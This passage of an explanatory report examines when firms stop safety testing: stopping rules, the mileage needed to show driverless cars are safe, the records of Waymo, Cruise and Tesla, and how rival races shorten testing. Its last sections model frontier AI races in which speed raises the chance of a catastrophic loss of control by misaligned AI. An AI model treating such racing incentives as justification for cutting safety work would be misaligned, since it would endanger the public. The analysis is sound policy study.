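So far the firm has known all its numbers and acted on them. Real firms have to estimate the numbers, and the people who make the decision have interests of their own. In the example above, with an internalised loss of $5 billion, several common mistakes would have these effects:

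| What goes wrong | Firm stops at | Best for the firm | Risk at release | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff think the risk is half what it is | 26 months | 33 months | 3.6% | $23 million |
| The firm expects twice the market it gets | 26 months | 33 months | 3.6% | $23 million |
| The manager would lose only twice her launch bonus in an accident | 24 months | 33 months | 4.5% | $45 million |
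| Testing removes risk half as fast as planned | 33 months | 54 months | 9.5% | $109 million |
| The speed is uncertain, and the firm plans on the average | 33 months | 41 months | 4.9% | $15 million |

In every row the firm releases the car too early even by its own standards, before anyone considers the losses of other people.

The serious mistake is to overestimate k, the speed at which testing removes risk. A firm can't measure k directly, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of AI safety research removes. In his scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 17 months to bring the risk below a set limit, or 30 months if the research were only 57% as productive.

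A firm can underestimate its risk even if its estimate of k, the rate at which testing reduces risk, is unbiased. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the firm plans on the average, 0.10. It expects a risk of 1.8% after 33 months, but the actual risk will be either 9.5% or about 0.3%, an average of 4.9%. The average is higher than the firm expects because a low k adds much more risk than a high k removes. The firm should test for eight more months to account for this uncertainty.

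*AdaStop* (2026) describes rules for deciding when to stop testing a neural network if each check costs money. The basic rule is to stop when the estimated share of faulty results falls below the cost of a check divided by the value of finding a fault. If a check costs $2 and finding a fault is worth $100, the threshold is 2%, so a tester who has found one fault in 100 checks would stop. Under a stricter rule for people who want to avoid risk, the tester stops only when the top of the plausible range for the share of faulty results is below the threshold. After one fault in 100 checks, the usual 95% range reaches 5.4%, so testing continues.

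Tests can also reveal new faults, which the model's smooth curve does not allow for. Suppose that a test after 30 months exposes a problem, and the engineers raise their estimate of the risk from the expected 2.5% to 10%. The firm now needs 17 more months of testing instead of three. If it keeps to the original date anyway, it loses about $150 million of the project's value. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) treats release as a sequential decision, which the firm revisits as its evidence changes. Changing the release date is harder for a firm that has already promised customers a date or, like Boeing, a result. The calculation should include any loss from breaking that promise, but not the money already spent on testing.

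Managers with good information may still stop testing too soon. The manager in the table receives a bonus when the car launches and would lose twice that amount after an accident, while the firm would lose five times what it gains from the launch. So she prefers to launch nine months earlier than the firm's owners would. Uber's milestone bonuses could have had this effect, and so could Michael Teal's reward at Boeing, although his stock options would lose value if the company did badly. A manager who gets no credit for a launch but all the blame for an accident will instead test for too long.

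Optimism is harder to correct because optimistic developers do not know they are optimistic. Guerreiro and his colleagues assume, without measuring it, that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does. They show that, if this is true, making an optimistic developer pay for all the harm it causes would not be enough, because it would underestimate how much it would have to pay.

A firm also has little reason to look for such mistakes. In the first row of the table, underestimating the risk by half costs the firm $23 million, less than 4% of the project's value to it. If an accident would also cost other people $15 billion, the same mistake raises their expected losses by about $224 million.

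## What testing can show about rare failures

A firm needs to estimate its residual risk before it can decide when to stop testing, and it cannot estimate the risk of a road death quickly. Uber's test cars drove about 560,000 miles on the Tempe route. An average American driver would have a 99.4% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. A car a hundred times as deadly would still have a better than even chance, so a clean record over that distance would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe.

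### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose a car causes deaths at a steady average rate of f per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing one is

exp(−fn)

Testers want to drive far enough that a car as bad as this would probably have killed someone. If they accept a 5% chance that such a car slips through with a clean record, they set exp(−fn) equal to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(20)/f ≈ 3/f

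To rule out a rate of one death per million miles with 95% confidence, a fleet needs to drive about three million miles without a death. The 95% means that cars with that death rate or a higher one would produce such a record at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the cars have a 95% chance of being safer than that rate, because that chance also depends on how safe the design seemed before testing.

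In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Putting an operator in each car at roughly $1 a mile would cost $275 million in wages. The operators would also distort the results by preventing some of the deaths that the test was meant to count.

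A fleet with no deaths needs the fewest test miles, 275 million. By the same reasoning, it would need about 435 million miles in total after one death and about 580 million after two. Even a fleet five times as safe as the average driver would have a 45% chance of a fatal crash within 275 million miles, and so of failing the shortest version of the test.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more demanding evidence, and for less serious events:

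| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure for deaths in the second row is so large because the fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths before anyone could estimate the rate that precisely.

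Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo had driven just over 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to Quartz, and 271.3 million by June, according to Waymo. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 55 years to drive 11 billion.

### When the software changes

Waymo's total mileage now nearly equals the distance in the first row of the table, but this does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. In addition, the American average includes rural highways, while Waymo's figures come from city streets.

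Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Developers of driverless cars change both all the time. An update may repair one fault and introduce another, so the strictest approach would be to restart the count after every update. If Waymo updated its software every month, it would drive about 17 million miles with each version. A month without a death would then rule out only death rates at least 16 times the human rate.

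Counting only the miles driven by the current software version would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same from one version to the next. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and argues, correctly, that splitting them would leave too little data to compare. But anyone who relies on the pooled record is assuming that the latest update made nothing important worse, and needs other evidence for that.

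An update can also fail to repair the fault it targets. After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's mileage was growing quickly, so the later incidents do not show that the update made the cars worse, but a fix that worked should have left very few.

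Changes in use matter as much as changes in software, and the 271.3 million miles do not include any on freeways.

### Smaller failures and simulated ones

Because deaths are too rare to count, developers count injuries and crashes instead. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times, so developers can measure a fleet's injury rate in a small fraction of the miles needed to measure its death rate. Estimating deaths from injuries is difficult, however. Human drivers have a fairly stable ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones, but a machine may fail differently, for example by avoiding nearly all minor collisions while occasionally failing to detect a pedestrian.

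Waymo's injury crashes seem less likely to be serious than those of human drivers. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, but 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only about 50% fewer front-to-rear ones. Judging the cars by front-to-rear collisions alone would have badly underestimated their safety.

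Near misses are even more common, and they can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes or passed school buses. Neither fault therefore appeared in the crash statistics, and regulators acted on the near misses. But no one knows how many near misses correspond to one death, so they are better for finding faults than for estimating risk.

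Simulation helps because testers can choose which situations the car faces. Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly once every 50,000 miles, and the developer wants such encounters to cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/f rule, showing this on the road would take 300 million miles without a death. But a car has only 2,000 such encounters in 100 million miles, so the developer needs to show only that fewer than one in 2,000 is fatal. By the same rule, that takes 6,000 simulated encounters without a death, which a simulator could perhaps run in an afternoon.

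A simulation is only as good as its model of the pedestrian, and it tests only situations the developer has thought of. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive, because any sober driver who kept to the speed limit would avoid many of the crashes that speeding and drunk drivers start. Neither result covers crashes that a person would never have caused, such as the one in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly discarded its record of which way a pedestrian was walking.

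Kalra and Paddock recommended using all these methods, along with pilot studies, but thought developers might still be unable to establish safety before release.

### The case for releasing early

If nobody can prove that an autonomous car is safe without putting it on the road, a rule that requires proof before release would keep it off the road forever. Meanwhile, people would keep driving, which by RAND's figure led to 35,092 deaths in 2015. If autonomous cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. A regulator that delayed them for a year would be responsible for those deaths in much the same way as for deaths in the cars it approved, although nobody could name the victims.

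Kalra and Groves's model for RAND favoured releasing cars that were only 10% safer than the average driver. Their full study, *The Enemy of Good*, also tested waiting only until the cars were 75% safer. Early release still saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all scenarios, and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The scenarios differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved.

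Waymo's record has strengthened the argument for deploying before a lower death rate can be shown. The company still cannot show one, but it estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes, 87 of them involving pedestrians.

Even if cars improve through use, as the model assumes, critics have three main replies.

Kalra herself feared a backlash after a bad crash. Suppose launching a year early would save 350 lives, but a crash would halt the industry for three years, when its cars would otherwise have saved 3,000 lives a year. The halt would lead to 9,000 more deaths, so launching early would be a mistake if it raised the chance of a halt by more than about four percentage points. So far, backlash has mainly affected the companies responsible. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, while Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020 and kept adding cities.

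An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. If human drivers killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars covering the same distance killed 60 and 30, total deaths would fall by 10% even though pedestrian deaths rose by 50%. Pedestrians might reasonably object, since they get none of the benefit. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 93% fewer crashes, but another company's cars might well increase the risk to pedestrians.

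The most serious difficulty is that nobody can know at release that a car is 10% safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles of driving for deaths, and more than 700 million even for injuries. The developer therefore has to rely on its own judgement, which may be optimistic. If its staff underestimate the risk by half, a car they believe to be 10% safer than a human driver is 80% more dangerous.

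This justifies starting with a small fleet, publishing the miles and the injuries, and expanding only as the evidence comes in, but it doesn't justify waiting for perfection. A hundred cars could drive the 3.9 million miles in the table in about two months while exposing relatively few people to a mistake.

### Waymo's record

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after Google started the project. It now operates in 15 American cities. Through June 2026 its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

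The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the 82% reduction would still be more than 70%.

Researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. A study with the insurer Swiss Re checked whether Waymo's cars do well only because they are newer than most, and found that Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

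The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. The 68% reduction in Waymo's crashes comes from this count, over 50 million driverless miles. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

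The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. The institute found a reduction of only 35% there, the smallest in any city with plenty of data, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest in any city. Both may be right, because they cover different years and the institute's figure includes crashes without injuries. But the difference shows how much the result can depend on what analysts count.

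Freeways are Waymo's weak point. The California DMV barred the company from them on November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Safety problems had already stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

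The department said cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The later freeway rides are a stronger candidate for premature deployment than the first ones because Waymo knew about the fault by then.

A week after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for the problem with closed freeway lanes, which Waymo had not yet finished repairing. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signals and then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Two federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

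### Cruise's crash and closure

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and soon added Phoenix and Austin. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

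On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained in a recall notice that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull out of traffic.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash. Officials said the video Cruise first showed them ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business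 would need.

According to the recall notice, a similar collision might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so there was a 61% to 95% chance that the fault would not have shown up by then. A few more months on the road would probably not have exposed it. But an engineer could have asked what the car would do with a person underneath it and tested that in a simulator.

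The institute found 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a driver would have reported, but this count adds little because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to turn it into a rate.

### Tesla's rollout

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Using observers is sensible, but it makes the crash record harder to interpret. If observers catch nine out of ten dangerous errors, the record will look ten times better than it would with the software alone, and the company will learn the difference only when it removes them.

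Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* reported that by September 2026 Tesla was offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi, and NHTSA had opened an investigation. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) counted eight crashes in the first two months of the service.

Whether eight crashes is a good record depends partly on how many miles the vehicles drove. Human drivers in the institute's study had about four reportable crashes per million miles. Eight crashes in two million miles would match that rate, but eight in 200,000 miles would be ten times as high. Some of the eight may also have been too minor for a human driver to report.

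Tesla's remote staff also make its crash record harder to interpret. Tesla classed one crash it reported to NHTSA as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than its miles. Motorhead is a persistent critic of the company, and a small fleet's crash rate can vary by chance, so the argument justifies asking Tesla for better data but doesn't establish that its cars are dangerous.

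### Whether longer testing made the difference

Waymo took the longest to open a driverless service and has by far the best evidence of safety. The extra time probably helped, but the comparison with other companies is much less clear than it looks. Cruise had worked on driverless cars since 2013, and it lost its permits partly over what it told regulators, which extra testing would not have changed.

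The companies also differ in their equipment. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Alphabet could afford to fund Waymo for years without a profit, and its wealth paid for better sensors and more staff as well as the long testing. The companies also drive in different places, with different numbers of people watching.

A comparison within Waymo avoids most of these problems. Its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers on city streets, where it had tested for longest. But a regulator has judged them an imminent hazard on freeways, where Waymo says it had driven only limited miles. Freeway construction zones may simply be harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. It is still the best available evidence that experience in one setting does not make up for a lack of it in another.

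A fairer test of the three companies would compare their injury rates over, say, their first 5 million driverless miles, but according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

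## How rivals shorten testing

The firm in the stopping model had no competitors, so waiting another month only meant earning its money a month later. Suppose now that another company is working on a similar car. Each month there is a 5% chance that it finishes and takes the whole market while the firm is still testing. This monthly chance is the rival hazard, h. The chance that the market is still open after T months is exp(−hT), so the project is worth

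exp(−(r + h)T)·[V − p(T)·L]

This is the earlier formula with r + h in place of r. The risk at which the firm stops testing changes in the same way:

p* = [(r + h)/(k + r + h)]·(V/L)

With the same numbers as before, the firm stops testing after 19 months instead of 33 and accepts a risk of 7.5% instead of 1.8%. The rival has the same effect as raising the monthly discount rate from 1% to 6%, as if the firm's investors expected to double their money every year.

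| Rival hazard per month | Firm stops after | Risk at release | Chance that the rival gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 months | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1% | 27 months | 3.3% | 24% |
| 5% | 19 months | 7.5% | 61% |
| 10% | 16 months | 10.5% | 79% |
| 20% | 13 months | 13.5% | 93% |

Even a rival hazard of 1% a month shortens testing by six months, while an increase from 10% to 20% shortens it by less than three. However high the hazard, the firm tests for at least nine months, because before then the risk of an accident is above 20% and its expected cost is more than the market is worth.

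Shortening testing makes sense for the firm. If it kept testing for 33 months, the market would have only a 19% chance of still being open, and the project would be worth $125 million instead of $200 million. But other people bear much of the cost. If an accident would cost them $15 billion, shorter testing raises their expected loss at release from about $270 million to $1.1 billion.

A rival rarely takes the whole market. American Airlines, for example, split its 2011 order between Airbus and Boeing. If the rival took half the market and the firm could keep testing for the other half, it would stop testing after about 23 months, at a risk of 5.1%.

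Nobody can measure h, so managers have to guess it from press releases and rumours, and a mistaken fear shortens testing as much as a justified one. The hazard also depends on the rival's plans. If the rival hears about the 19-month plan and hurries, raising h to 10%, the firm will cut about three more months of testing. A rule requiring both companies to test for 33 months would remove the rival hazard for that time, as long as both obeyed it.

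### Patent races and preemption

Economists first studied races like this for patents, where the first inventor takes the prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for research at the start, and a firm that pays more can expect to finish sooner. Each firm's profit formula adds its rivals' combined chance of success to the interest rate, just as h is added above. When more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner. Suppose a firm working alone would need ten years on average. With two firms, each might spend less and need twelve years, but the first success would come after six years on average.

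Lee and Wilde (1980) pointed out in *Market structure and innovation* that whether competitors speed each other up depends on how they pay their costs. In Loury's model, firms pay everything in advance, so a new rival only makes it more likely that they have wasted their money. If firms instead pay month by month and stop when one of them wins, a new rival makes each of them work faster. Testing is mostly a monthly cost, in wages for engineers and vehicle operators, so the second model is probably closer to the companies in this report.

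The number of rivals can matter less than whether they can catch up. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that a firm with a tiny lead could behave like a monopolist. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, extended this to races that depend partly on luck. In its basic example, the market is too small for both firms to make money if both stay in the race. The leader will always reach the point where continuing is worthwhile before the follower does. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck.

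A firm that is behind stays in the race only if it has some chance of taking the lead. It can have that chance when research has several stages and it may finish one of them first, or when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Competition is therefore fiercest between firms that are nearly level. A leader that nobody can overtake faces almost no risk of a rival finishing first, so it can test for as long as a monopolist would. Uber's self-driving cars needed human help hundreds of times as often as Waymo's. By this reasoning, Uber should have given up unless it expected a leap forward, and its chief executive did consider closing the self-driving unit.

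In these patent models, the winner's invention is equally good whenever it arrives. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) instead examines how long to keep improving something before releasing it, which is the choice that matters for testing. Two researchers each make a breakthrough in secret and then decide when to publish, without knowing whether the other is about to. Whoever publishes second gets nothing. As breakthroughs become more frequent, researchers publish sooner and the quality of their work falls.

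One of their examples is Charles Darwin, who wanted to write a complete account of natural selection. In 1858 he received a paper from Alfred Russel Wallace, realised he might lose priority, and decided to publish a short sketch instead.

They also found that researchers with better tools for developing their ideas can produce better work in less time, despite the race. The same happens in the stopping model. At a rival hazard of 5%, doubling the speed at which the firm's tests remove risk means it releases after 12 months instead of 19, with a risk of 4.6% instead of 7.5%.

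### When competition makes firms more careful

Competition can also raise quality if buyers can observe how safe a product is and buy it repeatedly. If one taxi company has a crash, passengers who also have a rival's app can switch the same day, while a monopoly's customers may have no alternative. A firm that expects its customers to switch has more to lose from an accident. In the stopping model, a rival then increases both h and L, and the firm may test for longer.

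With a rival hazard of 5%, L, the firm's loss from an accident, would have to rise from $5 billion to about $21 billion to bring the risk at release back down to 1.8%. A firm that sells only this car cannot lose that much business, because the whole market is worth $1 billion to it. Even if an accident cost it that whole market as well as the original $5 billion, the firm would test for less than two months longer. A company with many other products, such as Boeing or Alphabet, could lose much more.

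Reputation works best for things that customers notice on most rides, such as a dirty car or a late arrival. Passengers cannot tell a 1.8% risk of a serious accident from a 7.5% risk until the accident happens, although published crash records help once a fleet is large. Reputation does less to protect pedestrians, who are not customers. Pleasing passengers can even conflict with safety, since they dislike hard braking, which Uber reportedly counted as a "bad experience".

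### Models of AI races

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, may face a different kind of accident that harms the winner and the losers alike. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this risk as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

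The danger depends on the number of teams, how much they mind losing to one another, and what they know. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster. In this example, the range of possible capability is twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
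|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete and as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, and so do two teams that know they are close in capability. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, take full precautions, because cutting them would add to the danger and only slightly improve the odds of winning.

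Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. If teams are not very hostile to one another and capability has little effect on who wins, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If capability has a large effect and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that took risks.

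Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked which habits would spread if developers copied whoever did best. Safe developers move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. When the race is short and the final prize is large, the developers as a group do better by being safe if the probability of a setback is above

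1 − 1/s

If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but developers keep only the share that setbacks leave them. For individuals the comparison is different. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half at best. So safe habits spread only if the probability is above

1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster falls between them, the developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads anyway. Below 33%, the group does better by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues warn that regulating it could do harm. That advice depends on whose welfare one counts. They showed that their results still hold when a setback also hurts the other developers, but a member of the public with no share in the prize would judge a 30% chance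 of disaster very differently.

### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

In the models above, teams either choose once or copy others. Real companies can watch a rival and change speed in response, which might allow them to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other in this way. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

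If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is not stable for both to race, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, the firms may race forever or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example, two firms that start level would each be 16% better off if both kept pace with safety research than if both raced. But a leader that slows down when its rival never does is 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, so both firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

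Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the risk is higher, or firms care more about the future. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that develops a model internally for some time can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. When risk is in the middle range, pacing can fail if the rival takes too long to find out.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which discourages the rival from doing so in the first place. Frontier AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the second model probably describes them better, at least as long as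 a single lead does not decide the whole race.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the problem. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. In its model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Using a smaller share gives safety research more time, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer.

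Gan's model assumes that racing companies spend 50% and get through the period in 18 months. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the rewards for being first until racing companies would choose 50%. For companies under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the model gives spending of 0.06% and a period of 69 months.

The companies move faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the market. In Gan's calibration, a company with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three with no lead. Second, speed creates a hazard externality, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies but each counts only its own third of the extra danger it creates.

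A company waits another month if doing so would reduce the total hazard by enough to justify the delay. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing company loses the same 0.25% by waiting, plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. It counts only a third of the hazard, so the reduction must be at least three times the sum of these losses, or about 8.3%.

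| | Hazard cut needed to justify a month | Share spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither the contest nor the hazard externality alone comes close to producing the full race. The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first closes 61%, leaving 39% for the contest. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the externality for 35%.

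The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an input from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the model is not evidence that racing is this dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with 25%, another group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then reduces the chance from 25% to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that gap if one removes it first and 20% if one removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap in this case.

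The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the externality alone then push companies past 50%, whatever the reward for being first. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, which makes each month riskier and hurrying through relatively more attractive. The calibration fails, too, if a year's pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems rather than from building new ones. The companies can still race in such cases. When Gan kept the original reward for being first and shortened the takeoff to 12 months, they spent 95% on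 capability, the most the model allows.

The 69 months should be taken even less literally than the 75%. Computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so even 0.06% of it eventually becomes a large amount. Companies that had almost stopped improving their products might not be able to pay for that growth. A rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year seems more realistic, but it would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. The model also leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone outside the three companies, so the common rule is the best choice only for the industry.

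More rivals make the race worse here, as they usually do in Armstrong's model. Two companies would spend 11% on capability, three 50% and four 95%. This assumes that each company's share of the danger shrinks as others join. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

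In the model, requiring more safety research helps much less without a common rule on speed. If all three companies had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would also raise the share for capability to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model because it covers audits but not speed.

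### One company's restraint, and open publication

Suppose one of the three companies voluntarily slows down to 0.06%. The others reduce their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the company's own third of the danger, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed down at all.

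If one of the three companies slows down, it gives up most of its chance of winning, while the other two continue to create danger for everyone, including it. A promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each could gain by secretly going faster than the agreed speed. Under a binding rule, all three finish together, so slowing down puts none of them at a disadvantage. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals sometimes speed up. Gan found that this happens if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

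In the model, open publication slows the race as much as a common rule does. Gan assumes that every company publishes each capability finding immediately, so they all work from the same technology and none can get ahead. Each company's research also brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the company weighs the whole danger against the whole gain in time.

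This is an ideal case, since companies that delay publication keep a head start, and those that hold back some of their research can compete on that. Foreign companies could also use the findings. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model doesn't cover what a criminal might do with the published research. Gan presents the result as a benchmark, and it works better as an explanation of why companies race than as advice to publish everything.

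### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

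The player ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), or half that in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. A single Unsafe choice was tempting because it was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe, with a risk of at most about 10% over nine rounds.

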